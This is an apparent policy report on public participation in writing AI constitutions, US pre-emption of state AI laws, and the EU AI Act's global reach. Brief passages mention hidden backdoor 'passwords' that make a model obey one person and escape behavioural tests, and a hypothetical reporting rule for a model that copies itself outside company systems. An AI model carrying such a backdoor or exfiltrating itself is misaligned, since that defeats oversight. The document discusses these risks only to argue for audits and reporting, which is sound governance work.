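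Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

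The organisers then chose the most widely supported statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This wording suits Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which a model writes two answers to a prompt and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the one chosen.

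### The consensus score

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, so a simple count would have favoured the larger group. The organisers instead ranked statements by "group-aware consensus". For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees as (agree + 1) / (votes + 2), then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme scores when few people have voted, so three agreements out of three count as 80%.

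Suppose there are two groups of 100 and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95 | 35 | 130 | 96/102 × 36/102 ≈ 0.33 |
| Statement Y | 60 | 60 | 120 | 61/102 × 61/102 ≈ 0.36 |

Y ranks higher even though ten fewer people support it, because low support in either group pulls the whole score down.

Neither statement would have met the public constitution's cut-off of 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to qualify. The organisers set the cut-off by working down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution because a document of similar length was less likely to disrupt training.

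The process was close to requiring a supermajority in both groups, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. This requirement protects the smaller group well, but it does much less for people who fit neither group, since Polis still assigns them to one. A high cut-off also favours statements that hardly anyone would dispute. Most people want a respectful chatbot, but they may disagree about whether a blunt answer is disrespectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge leaving the model to settle conflicts between principles.

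### How the public's model differed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described what a model should do more often than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
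|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ test) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means that people would judge the standard model less harmful about 53% of the time. This difference was only just statistically significant. The public's principles therefore barely reduced the model's ability and appear to have made it less biased.

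The public model also discussed some subjects more freely. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. However, its answers to political questions matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less closely, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle. If members of the public write rules for a model but can't check whether it follows them, they have to rely on the developer's word.

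### What the companies did next

In 2023, OpenAI started Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that granted $100,000 to each of ten teams to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes OpenAI's related partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project to test "alignment assemblies".

OpenAI later tried to use public input to change its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement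 arose because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to an internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. It also warned that changes to higher-ranking rules in the Model Spec were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

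In December 2025, Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview nearly 81,000 of its users. It asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%), while 15% raised governance, a category that included weak democratic oversight.

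Anthropic says that the interviews "help shape how we build Claude". Most of the follow-up it announced was further research, including a study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. In a separate survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts.

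### A constitution without the public

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Its title page credits five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors". Anthropic's announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no public process. Speaking for himself in a talk that March, Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, said that very few people write such documents and that Anthropic makes decisions about them in a way that is "pretty informal".

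Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the new constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment, even though Anthropic had shown that public input was practical. He overstates the disagreement by treating the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, because one side may omit a principle without rejecting it. But his main point is right. Publishing a constitution is a form of oversight because it lets people see what a company intends, but it gives them no power to change it.

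The new constitution is also harder for the public to write. The 2023 version was a list of principles, so the organisers could fill a similar list with winning statements. The 2026 version is a 79-page explanation of how Claude should weigh competing considerations, and nobody can assemble that from votes on one-line statements. People could more easily decide test cases, such as what a model should do when a user hints at suicide or asks for help with a misleading political advertisement. Carlsmith suggests comparing what different constitutions require in hypothetical cases with what the models do.

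He would rather have elected governments oversee these documents than "something like a focus group", because elections and legislatures are better tested. He adds that American democracy alone would not be enough, because the documents affect people everywhere. This is a reasonable view of who should have the final say, but a legislature deciding how a model should discuss suicide would still need evidence of what people want, and a good public process could supply it.

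### Citizens or customers

All of this input was advisory, which puts it near the bottom of Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels. A company sometimes has good reason to reject what participants prefer. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule might allow manipulation on a huge scale, a risk that someone judging a single answer would not see. But OpenAI also judged whether its own reasons were good enough. It could have sent each rejected proposal back to the participants with an explanation and published their reply.

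Some of the work also resembles market research. Anthropic interviewed its own customers and asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand". Their answers are good evidence of which products people want but poor evidence of which rules they would accept for everyone. A customer may enjoy flattery from a chatbot and still think that companies should not train chatbots to flatter. This criticism applies less to the 2023 experiment, which asked a sample of the public for general rules. OpenAI's study falls in between, since it sought general rules but asked people to judge answers one at a time, without weighing wider effects.

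Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that the effort failed because of low turnout. Few users will study a policy document in their spare time, which is a good reason to pay a smaller, randomly selected group to do it.

There is also evidence that language models oversimplify people's views when they summarise them. OpenAI found that its automated process missed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which a human researcher caught. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude assigned each person's hopes to a single category, so someone who wanted both a cure for a daughter's illness and more time with her would be counted under only one of them. Claude could record several worries per person and found 2.3 on average, so people probably have more than one hope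 too.

Human choices also remove disagreement. In the 2023 experiment, people did the merging and rewording, and the consensus score still removed most of it. OpenAI deliberately used only preferences that participants shared. A model has to behave in some way by default, so developers cannot satisfy everyone, but they can report what they left out. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both released their data, so others can repeat the analysis with a different method or model. Anyone using AI to summarise public input should also release their data and list the largest minority views next to the consensus.

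### Asking whether to build

A more serious limitation is that the organisers asked participants such a narrow question. In 2023 they removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They would presumably also have removed "Anthropic should not train a more powerful model". The exercise could therefore make a chatbot friendlier, but it could not lead to a decision against building one. Huang and colleagues warned that their work might do harm by distracting people from decisions about governance.

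A constitution could still affect some of those decisions. Claude's 2026 constitution tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The public might add a rule that a model should not help train its successor until outside evaluators approve the work. But Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and a company could use another model for AI research. A law that binds the company would be much more reliable than an instruction to its models.

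In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose public input at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all. They treat each stage as a voting problem with known solutions, drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

| Stage | What people would decide | Method |
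|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Which tests a system must pass, and with what scores | Elect a set of tests; take the median of proposed scores |
| Training data | How much of each kind of data to use | Divide the total according to people's preferred shares |
| Labelling | What to do when the people who label data disagree | A voting rule, or keep the whole range of answers |
| Design | Which of the workable designs to use | Elect one, or let people veto the worst |
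| Alignment | Which principles go in the constitution | Elect a set of principles |

Suppose five people say how many times in 10,000 attempts a model may give dangerous help with a biological weapon, and they answer 0, 1, 2, 5 and 500. The average is about 102, but the median is 2. If the last person raised their answer to 5,000 to get a looser rule, the average would rise to about 1,002 and the median would still be 2.

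Bachmann and colleagues point out that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees. Existing voting methods could guarantee each group a proportional share of the principles. This would be fairer in one sense than keeping only the principles everyone likes, but it could also put contradictory principles in the constitution, and the model would often have to choose between them.

Their proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tried it on a frontier model. It also requires a separate authorisation for each use, which works much better for a system that screens job applications than for a model with thousands of uses. For frontier models, the public would have to authorise the training run itself. Bachmann and colleagues recognise that developers can cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion. Voting theory can show how to combine people's views fairly, but a company doesn't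 have to act on the result unless a law or a binding promise requires it to.

### A council to choose constitutions

Frazier proposes using the government's buying power to give the public a say in how models behave. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would select three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. A developer that wanted the federal contracts covered by the rule would have to train models on one of the three, but could still sell differently trained models to other customers.

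This goes well beyond the companies' own exercises, because no company could veto the consequences of the council's decision. The council's job is also manageable, since a hundred people can compare finished documents and ask the writers hard questions, but would struggle to write 79 coherent pages themselves.

Frazier thinks few developers would give up such lucrative business, but Anthropic already has. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. The dispute also exposes a gap in the plan, because the department might want an exemption if the council chose a constitution that forbade mass surveillance. Military models already fall outside Claude's constitution. The law would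 have to bind the agencies that buy models as well as the companies that sell them.

Letting the council pick three whole documents would also favor the developers who wrote them. If Anthropic's constitution were among them, Anthropic would not have to change anything, while a rival might have to adopt a competitor's text that did not suit its training methods. Developers would lobby hard to have their own documents chosen, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect 100,000 signatures. The council would do better to write a short list of requirements and approve any constitution that met them.

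The federal AI testing centre would help prepare the council's training materials, analyse the submissions and evaluate the resulting models. This would give a lot of influence to an agency whose independence from the White House is in doubt. The council should be able to choose its own advisers, including critics of the industry.

Approving a text also does not determine how a model will behave. Carlsmith explains that much depends on training data and methods that companies keep private, and that Claude interprets the constitution when it helps to produce the data. He concedes that publishing the text would not reveal a hidden password that made a model obey one person. The council could partly address this by deciding 200 difficult cases and keeping half of them secret. Independent evaluators would run the 100 secret cases on each model, and a developer would qualify only if its model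 matched the council's decision in at least 95 and never crossed a limit the council had marked as absolute. The test could still miss a hidden password, so the contract should also give the evaluators access to the training data.

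## When a national government overrides local AI laws

The main American laws that require frontier developers to disclose anything are state laws, and Congress could override them because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law.

Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly, by describing in a statute the laws it wants to override. A federal statute can also override a state law without mentioning it, if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Courts occasionally find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state laws. Federal agencies can override state law too, but only with regulations that Congress gave them the power to make. A president's order cannot override state law. The president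 can tell officials to sue a state, or to withhold money where a statute allows it, but the state's law stays in force until a court or Congress overrides it.

Two Supreme Court cases about California pork laws show how much a challenge to a state law can depend on a federal statute. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. A federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and California lost because its sales ban effectively regulated them. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), producers challenged California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, most of them in other states. The producers had no federal statute to rely on, argued instead that California was burdening interstate commerce, and lost.

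### Ceilings and floors

A federal ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, while a floor lets them add to it. Suppose a federal law gives developers ten days to tell officials that a model has copied itself outside the company's systems. State A already requires a report within three days, State B allows 30 days and State C has no rule.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
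| No federal law | 3 days | 30 days | No duty |
| Federal floor | 3 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Federal ceiling | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Freeze on state laws, with no federal rule | No duty | No duty | No duty |

People in States B and C do equally well under a federal floor or a federal ceiling. The choice matters only to people in State A, who wanted stricter rules than Congress was willing to require.

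If a federal law preserves only stricter state rules, someone has to decide which rule is stricter. Deadlines are easy to compare, but the decision is harder if a state requires a report within three days only when the model has hurt somebody. That state would require faster reports than the federal law but cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by preserving any state duty that a company can meet while also obeying the federal law.

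### From a moratorium to a floor

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI. They put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill and later offered to cut it to five years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then considered attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December for lack of support.

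On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop officials from spending federal money to carry out the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*.

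Butler was right about the law, but an order can still pressure a state that needs federal money or wants to avoid a lawsuit. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", effectively conceding that the order could not override state laws on its own.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement that treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts do not have to agree with it.

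In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but not laws on how people use AI. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

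Bullock thinks the draft would have removed much more. Courts would probably ask what a state law does in practice, as they did with the pork ban, so a state could not save a rule about training by presenting it as a rule about sales. He expects the draft would have displaced Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft might also have displaced laws on chatbots for children, if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

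The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, has a narrower clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The clause has no end date, unlike the freeze in the June draft.

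The wording of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves a gap. Its federal duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its pre-emption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. A company whose model reached dangerous abilities with less computing power would have no federal duty to disclose its precautions, and no state could impose one. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could widen the gap by raising the federal thresholds. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its headings refer to "frontier AI", but Congress could close the gap by limiting pre-emption to companies with federal duties.

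The FRONTIER Act would leave states some room to act. A state could not require developers to get an outside body's approval before training or releasing a model, because the Act's preemption clause covers such requirements where they concern catastrophic risk. But a limit on using unreleased models for AI research is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, so a state could argue that the Act does not override it.

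On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that called for "floor preemption", meaning the bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that the rewritten bill will go before a Democratic House in January.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Could states go further? | Federal rules in return |
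|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (ten years, then five) | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | No | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (three years) | Laws specifically regulating model development | Not on development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (no end date) | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incidents | Not in those three areas | Much the same, plus emergency orders |
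| Trahan's November revision | Weaker laws | Yes | The revised bill's own rules |

### What has happened in court

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. The executive order had criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's act against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered decisions such as who gets a job or a mortgage. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the act in April. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department did not answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, so it is unclear how much the task force has done.

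The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department claimed the law would make developers discriminate by race and sex. The department can make this argument without a federal AI statute, but it would not work against a law that only requires safety reports.

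No court ruled on xAI's challenge to the Colorado AI Act. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, as Jenner & Block explained in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted the original law revised since he signed it in 2024.

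xAI also sued Minnesota in July over its ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people. The Justice Department is not a party to this case. It filed a statement of interest, which cited the executive order and argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was too broad. By the department's reading, the law would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

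The judge refused to block Minnesota's law on 31 July and again on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, so other states learned very little about whether their own laws are valid. Minnesota kept its law, and xAI appealed.

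Neither case concerned a frontier law. An interstate commerce challenge to California's SB 53 would have to overcome the *Ross* decision. A claim that the law forces companies to speak might do better. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. California would reply that a report on whether a model can help someone build a weapon is closer to a product warning than to a political opinion.

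### One rulebook or many

Supporters of a national standard point out that a developer trains one model and sells it in every state. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 38 states that enacted AI measures in 2025, and a start-up may struggle to find out which measures apply to it. Trahan's office makes this complaint about California's training-data law, which has no exemption for small developers. Industry groups such as CCIA also want a single rulebook, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). They fear that fifty sets of rules would weaken American companies against foreign competitors.

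The burden is much smaller for frontier developers. Only three states have comprehensive frontier laws, and these share nearly all their definitions. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Contradictory rules would be a real problem, for example if one state required a company to publish a security measure that another required it to keep secret. Congress could override state laws in such cases without preventing states from setting stricter requirements.

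State rules also face a democratic objection. Texans cannot vote in California, yet California's legislators may decide how a company assesses a model that Texans use. Congress represents both states, and the dangers of frontier AI cross state lines. The objection would be strong if California banned a model and the company then withdrew it everywhere, but it is weak against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information and places almost no burden on Texans.

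Bullock makes a better case for federal law by arguing that states lack the capacity to regulate frontier developers well. Illinois requires audits by competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to define competence, so companies may look for the most lenient auditor. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare outline of its precautions, and the state cannot realistically demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for auditors and for what developers publish about their precautions, but Bullock doubts that the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make this a priority.

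These reasons support a federal law, and a floor would satisfy them. Supporters of a ceiling have to show that stricter state laws do harm, and so far the states' experiments have mostly helped Congress. Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated SB 53 almost word for word. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress might have had no tested text to copy.

Opponents of pre-emption also point out that Congress rarely acts. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled, and that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny, and the three-year freeze would have blocked any that regulated AI development. A freeze with no federal standard would be worse, because states would have lost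 the power to legislate, Congress would not have used its own, and companies would continue to make the decisions without oversight from either.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to keep states involved in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' confidential reports, and could sue companies that broke the federal rules. Trahan's office argued for this approach in June, saying the federal government should not be a "single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. An administration friendly to a company could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply. Congress should let the state continue unless a judge finds that the federal case seeks an adequate remedy.

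### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, which generally may not add their own restrictions on matters it covers. For example, a French law that set a stricter deadline for reporting incidents involving frontier models would probably be invalid. Member states keep control of national security and may give workers stronger protection. The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. A national authority that needs help with a general-purpose model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but cannot itself fine the developer under those rules.

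Member states gave up this freedom in return for rules that already bind developers. Their ministers and the elected European Parliament voted on the EU AI Act, whereas no legislature voted on the American executive order of December 2025. But if the Commission is too slow to enforce its rules on frontier models, France cannot step in, as California can when Congress is slow to legislate.

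## Can one jurisdiction hold its rules against the global market?

A government may be free to regulate frontier models, but companies can sell them elsewhere. A company facing a strict new rule can leave the market, build a separate version that complies, or comply everywhere.

### How a company decides

A company can comply with a jurisdiction's rules by applying one standard worldwide or by keeping a separate version for that market. It chooses whichever costs less, and it stays in the market if its profit there exceeds that cost.

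Suppose a government makes developers put every frontier model through expensive safety tests and train it to refuse certain requests. A separate version for that market would cost a developer $400 million a year, because it would have to train and update two models. Following the rules everywhere would cost $250 million, including sales lost abroad to less restrictive rivals.

| | Large market | Small market acting alone | Small market that copies the large one | Four small markets acting together |
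|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before compliance | $2,000 million | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Extra cost of the cheaper way to comply | $250 million | $250 million | $5 million | $250 million |
| What the company does | Stays and complies worldwide | Leaves | Stays | Stays and complies worldwide |

A company will leave a small market over a rule that it would follow in a large one. Once it has changed its model for the large market, the small one can adopt the same rule with only some paperwork, so the rule spreads. Small countries therefore have a strong reason to copy large markets' rules, though their voters then live under rules they had no part in writing. Four small countries that agree on a common rule can get a company to comply when none of them could do so alone.

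A rule is less likely to spread if companies can easily confine it to one country. Showing a warning at the start of each chat might cost a company $2 million in one small country but $30 million worldwide, because it would irritate users. The company would show the warning only in that country, which could insist on it despite its size.

Companies also think about precedent. Suppose complying with a small country's rule would cost a company $20 million. Leaving would still make sense if it deterred a much larger jurisdiction from adopting a rule that would cost the company $250 million. Companies therefore have a reason to threaten to leave, and occasionally to do it, even when staying would be profitable.

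### The Brussels effect

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the worldwide spread of one large market's rules that occurs because companies find a single standard cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily follow EU rules outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. Building on Bradford's work, they list five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely.

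| Condition | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|
| A large market that a few multinational companies serve | Mostly. The EU has about 450 million people, and a few global companies sell the leading models there. |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Yes. CSIS found that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any American state. |
| Regulators who can write clear rules and enforce them | Partly. The Commission has strong powers but has made little use of them so far. |
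| Customers and companies that stay despite the extra cost | Partly. Businesses have few substitutes for the best models, but a developer can hold a model back from Europe. |
| Two versions that cost more than one | Yes for training and testing, but not for limits on who may use a model. |

Before the EU added rules for frontier models to its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect could reach general-purpose models if complying meant changing a system early in its development, when making a separate EU version is most expensive. This reasoning applies well to safety testing. Developers don't want to pay for a second training run just for Europe, and once they have tested a model to meet EU rules, the results are also useful for the same model elsewhere. The training data summaries required by the AI Act also benefit people outside Europe, because anyone can read them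 online.

The effect is much weaker for decisions a company makes before any sale. Most frontier training happens outside the EU, and the EU's main threat is to close its market. Suppose a developer has a model that could speed up its research and give it a lead worth $10 billion. If the European market is worth $2 billion a year to the developer, it might use the model internally and delay selling it in Europe. The EU can therefore influence how developers test the models they sell, but it has little control over how quickly they build the next ones.

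A single jurisdiction also has little control over models that people can download. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the example of the chatbot that the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025. Italy banned the app within 72 hours and regulators in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, but anyone could still download the model itself. CEPS wants the EU to impose duties on platforms that host model files, including GitHub and Hugging Face. That would probably stop most businesses from using a banned model, but it would not stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

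Evidence of the de jure effect is mixed. CSIS found the same core duties in the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, but on frontier AI, the EU and California seem to have borrowed from leading companies as much as from each other. Those companies had already promised much of what these duties require at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the American bills took the idea of a high compute threshold from an executive order by President Biden. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether a government copied the EU or responded to the same need.

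### California's different lever

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. A company can avoid a European sales rule by not selling in Europe, but to avoid duties that California imposes on developers, it would have to move its development staff out of the state, because refusing to serve Californians would not be enough.

Suppose a rule costs a developer $250 million a year and its annual profit from Californian customers is $150 million. If California could regulate only sales, the developer would stop selling there. But if moving out of the state would cost $1.5 billion, mostly because many researchers would quit, the company would need six years to recover the cost of leaving. California can therefore enforce a rule that costs the company more than it earns from Californian customers. The state can also regulate training and internal deployment directly,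 because the staff responsible for them work there.

California's leverage is also limited. It does not extend to developers in France or China, and a company can gradually open new offices elsewhere without announcing a departure. Much of the computing power is already in other states. Congress can also override California's rules, but not the EU's.

A company that must follow a strict rule at home may want its competitors to follow it too. Siegmann and Anderljung note that this has often happened with American environmental law, where companies bound by state rules lobbied for similar federal ones. They call the spread of Californian rules to the federal level a "California effect", and the reuse of SB 53's wording in Congress looks like an early case in AI.

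### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's influence over frontier developers faced its first real test in the summer of 2025, when the Commission invited companies to sign its voluntary Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

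Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the AI Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. But Meta stayed in the European market, where companies that don't sign the code must show in other ways that they comply with the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

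The signatures show that most leading developers preferred cooperating with the EU to fighting it. They had good reason to cooperate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signing was expected to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatures are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect, which would require a company to do something for users in Brazil or Kansas only because of European law. Most signatories already had safety frameworks, so the code may have mostly changed their paperwork.

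### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. The resulting law, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For most of these systems, the law moved companies' compliance deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new deadline is August 2028.

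The law firm CMS says the delay happened because technical standards and official guidance were late and many countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to follow rules before anyone had told them how. Critics can still point to the delay as proof that Europe gave way to the industry.

Both explanations could be true, but the details favour the second. American developers had the most to gain from weaker rules on frontier models, and Constantin notes that the EU left those rules untouched, which is hard to explain as a surrender to Silicon Valley. The Omnibus also added new prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Still, a government can also yield quietly by enforcing a rule slowly.

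### Trade pressure

The model of a company's choice assumes that the government will keep its rule whatever the company does. A powerful trading partner can pressure the government to drop the rule by making it expensive for people who have nothing to do with AI. If Washington responds to a European safety rule with a tariff on European cars, carmakers and their workers have a reason to campaign against the rule.

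The United States has used this kind of pressure on digital policy. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December his trade office threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named the AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The administration also criticised the Code of Practice and, Bertuzzi reports, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

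Canada's retreat shows that trade pressure can work on a country that sends most of its exports to the United States. The EU is harder to pressure because it can retaliate on a similar scale, and it kept its frontier AI rules. But a threat over chips is especially awkward for governments that want their own AI industry, because developers need American-designed chips to train models.

### Threats to leave

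In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it later signed the EU's Code of Practice. When California considered a stricter frontier bill in 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so the warning was never tested. SB 53, the milder law that followed, has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that companies would stay under stricter rules, because SB 53 requires so little of them.

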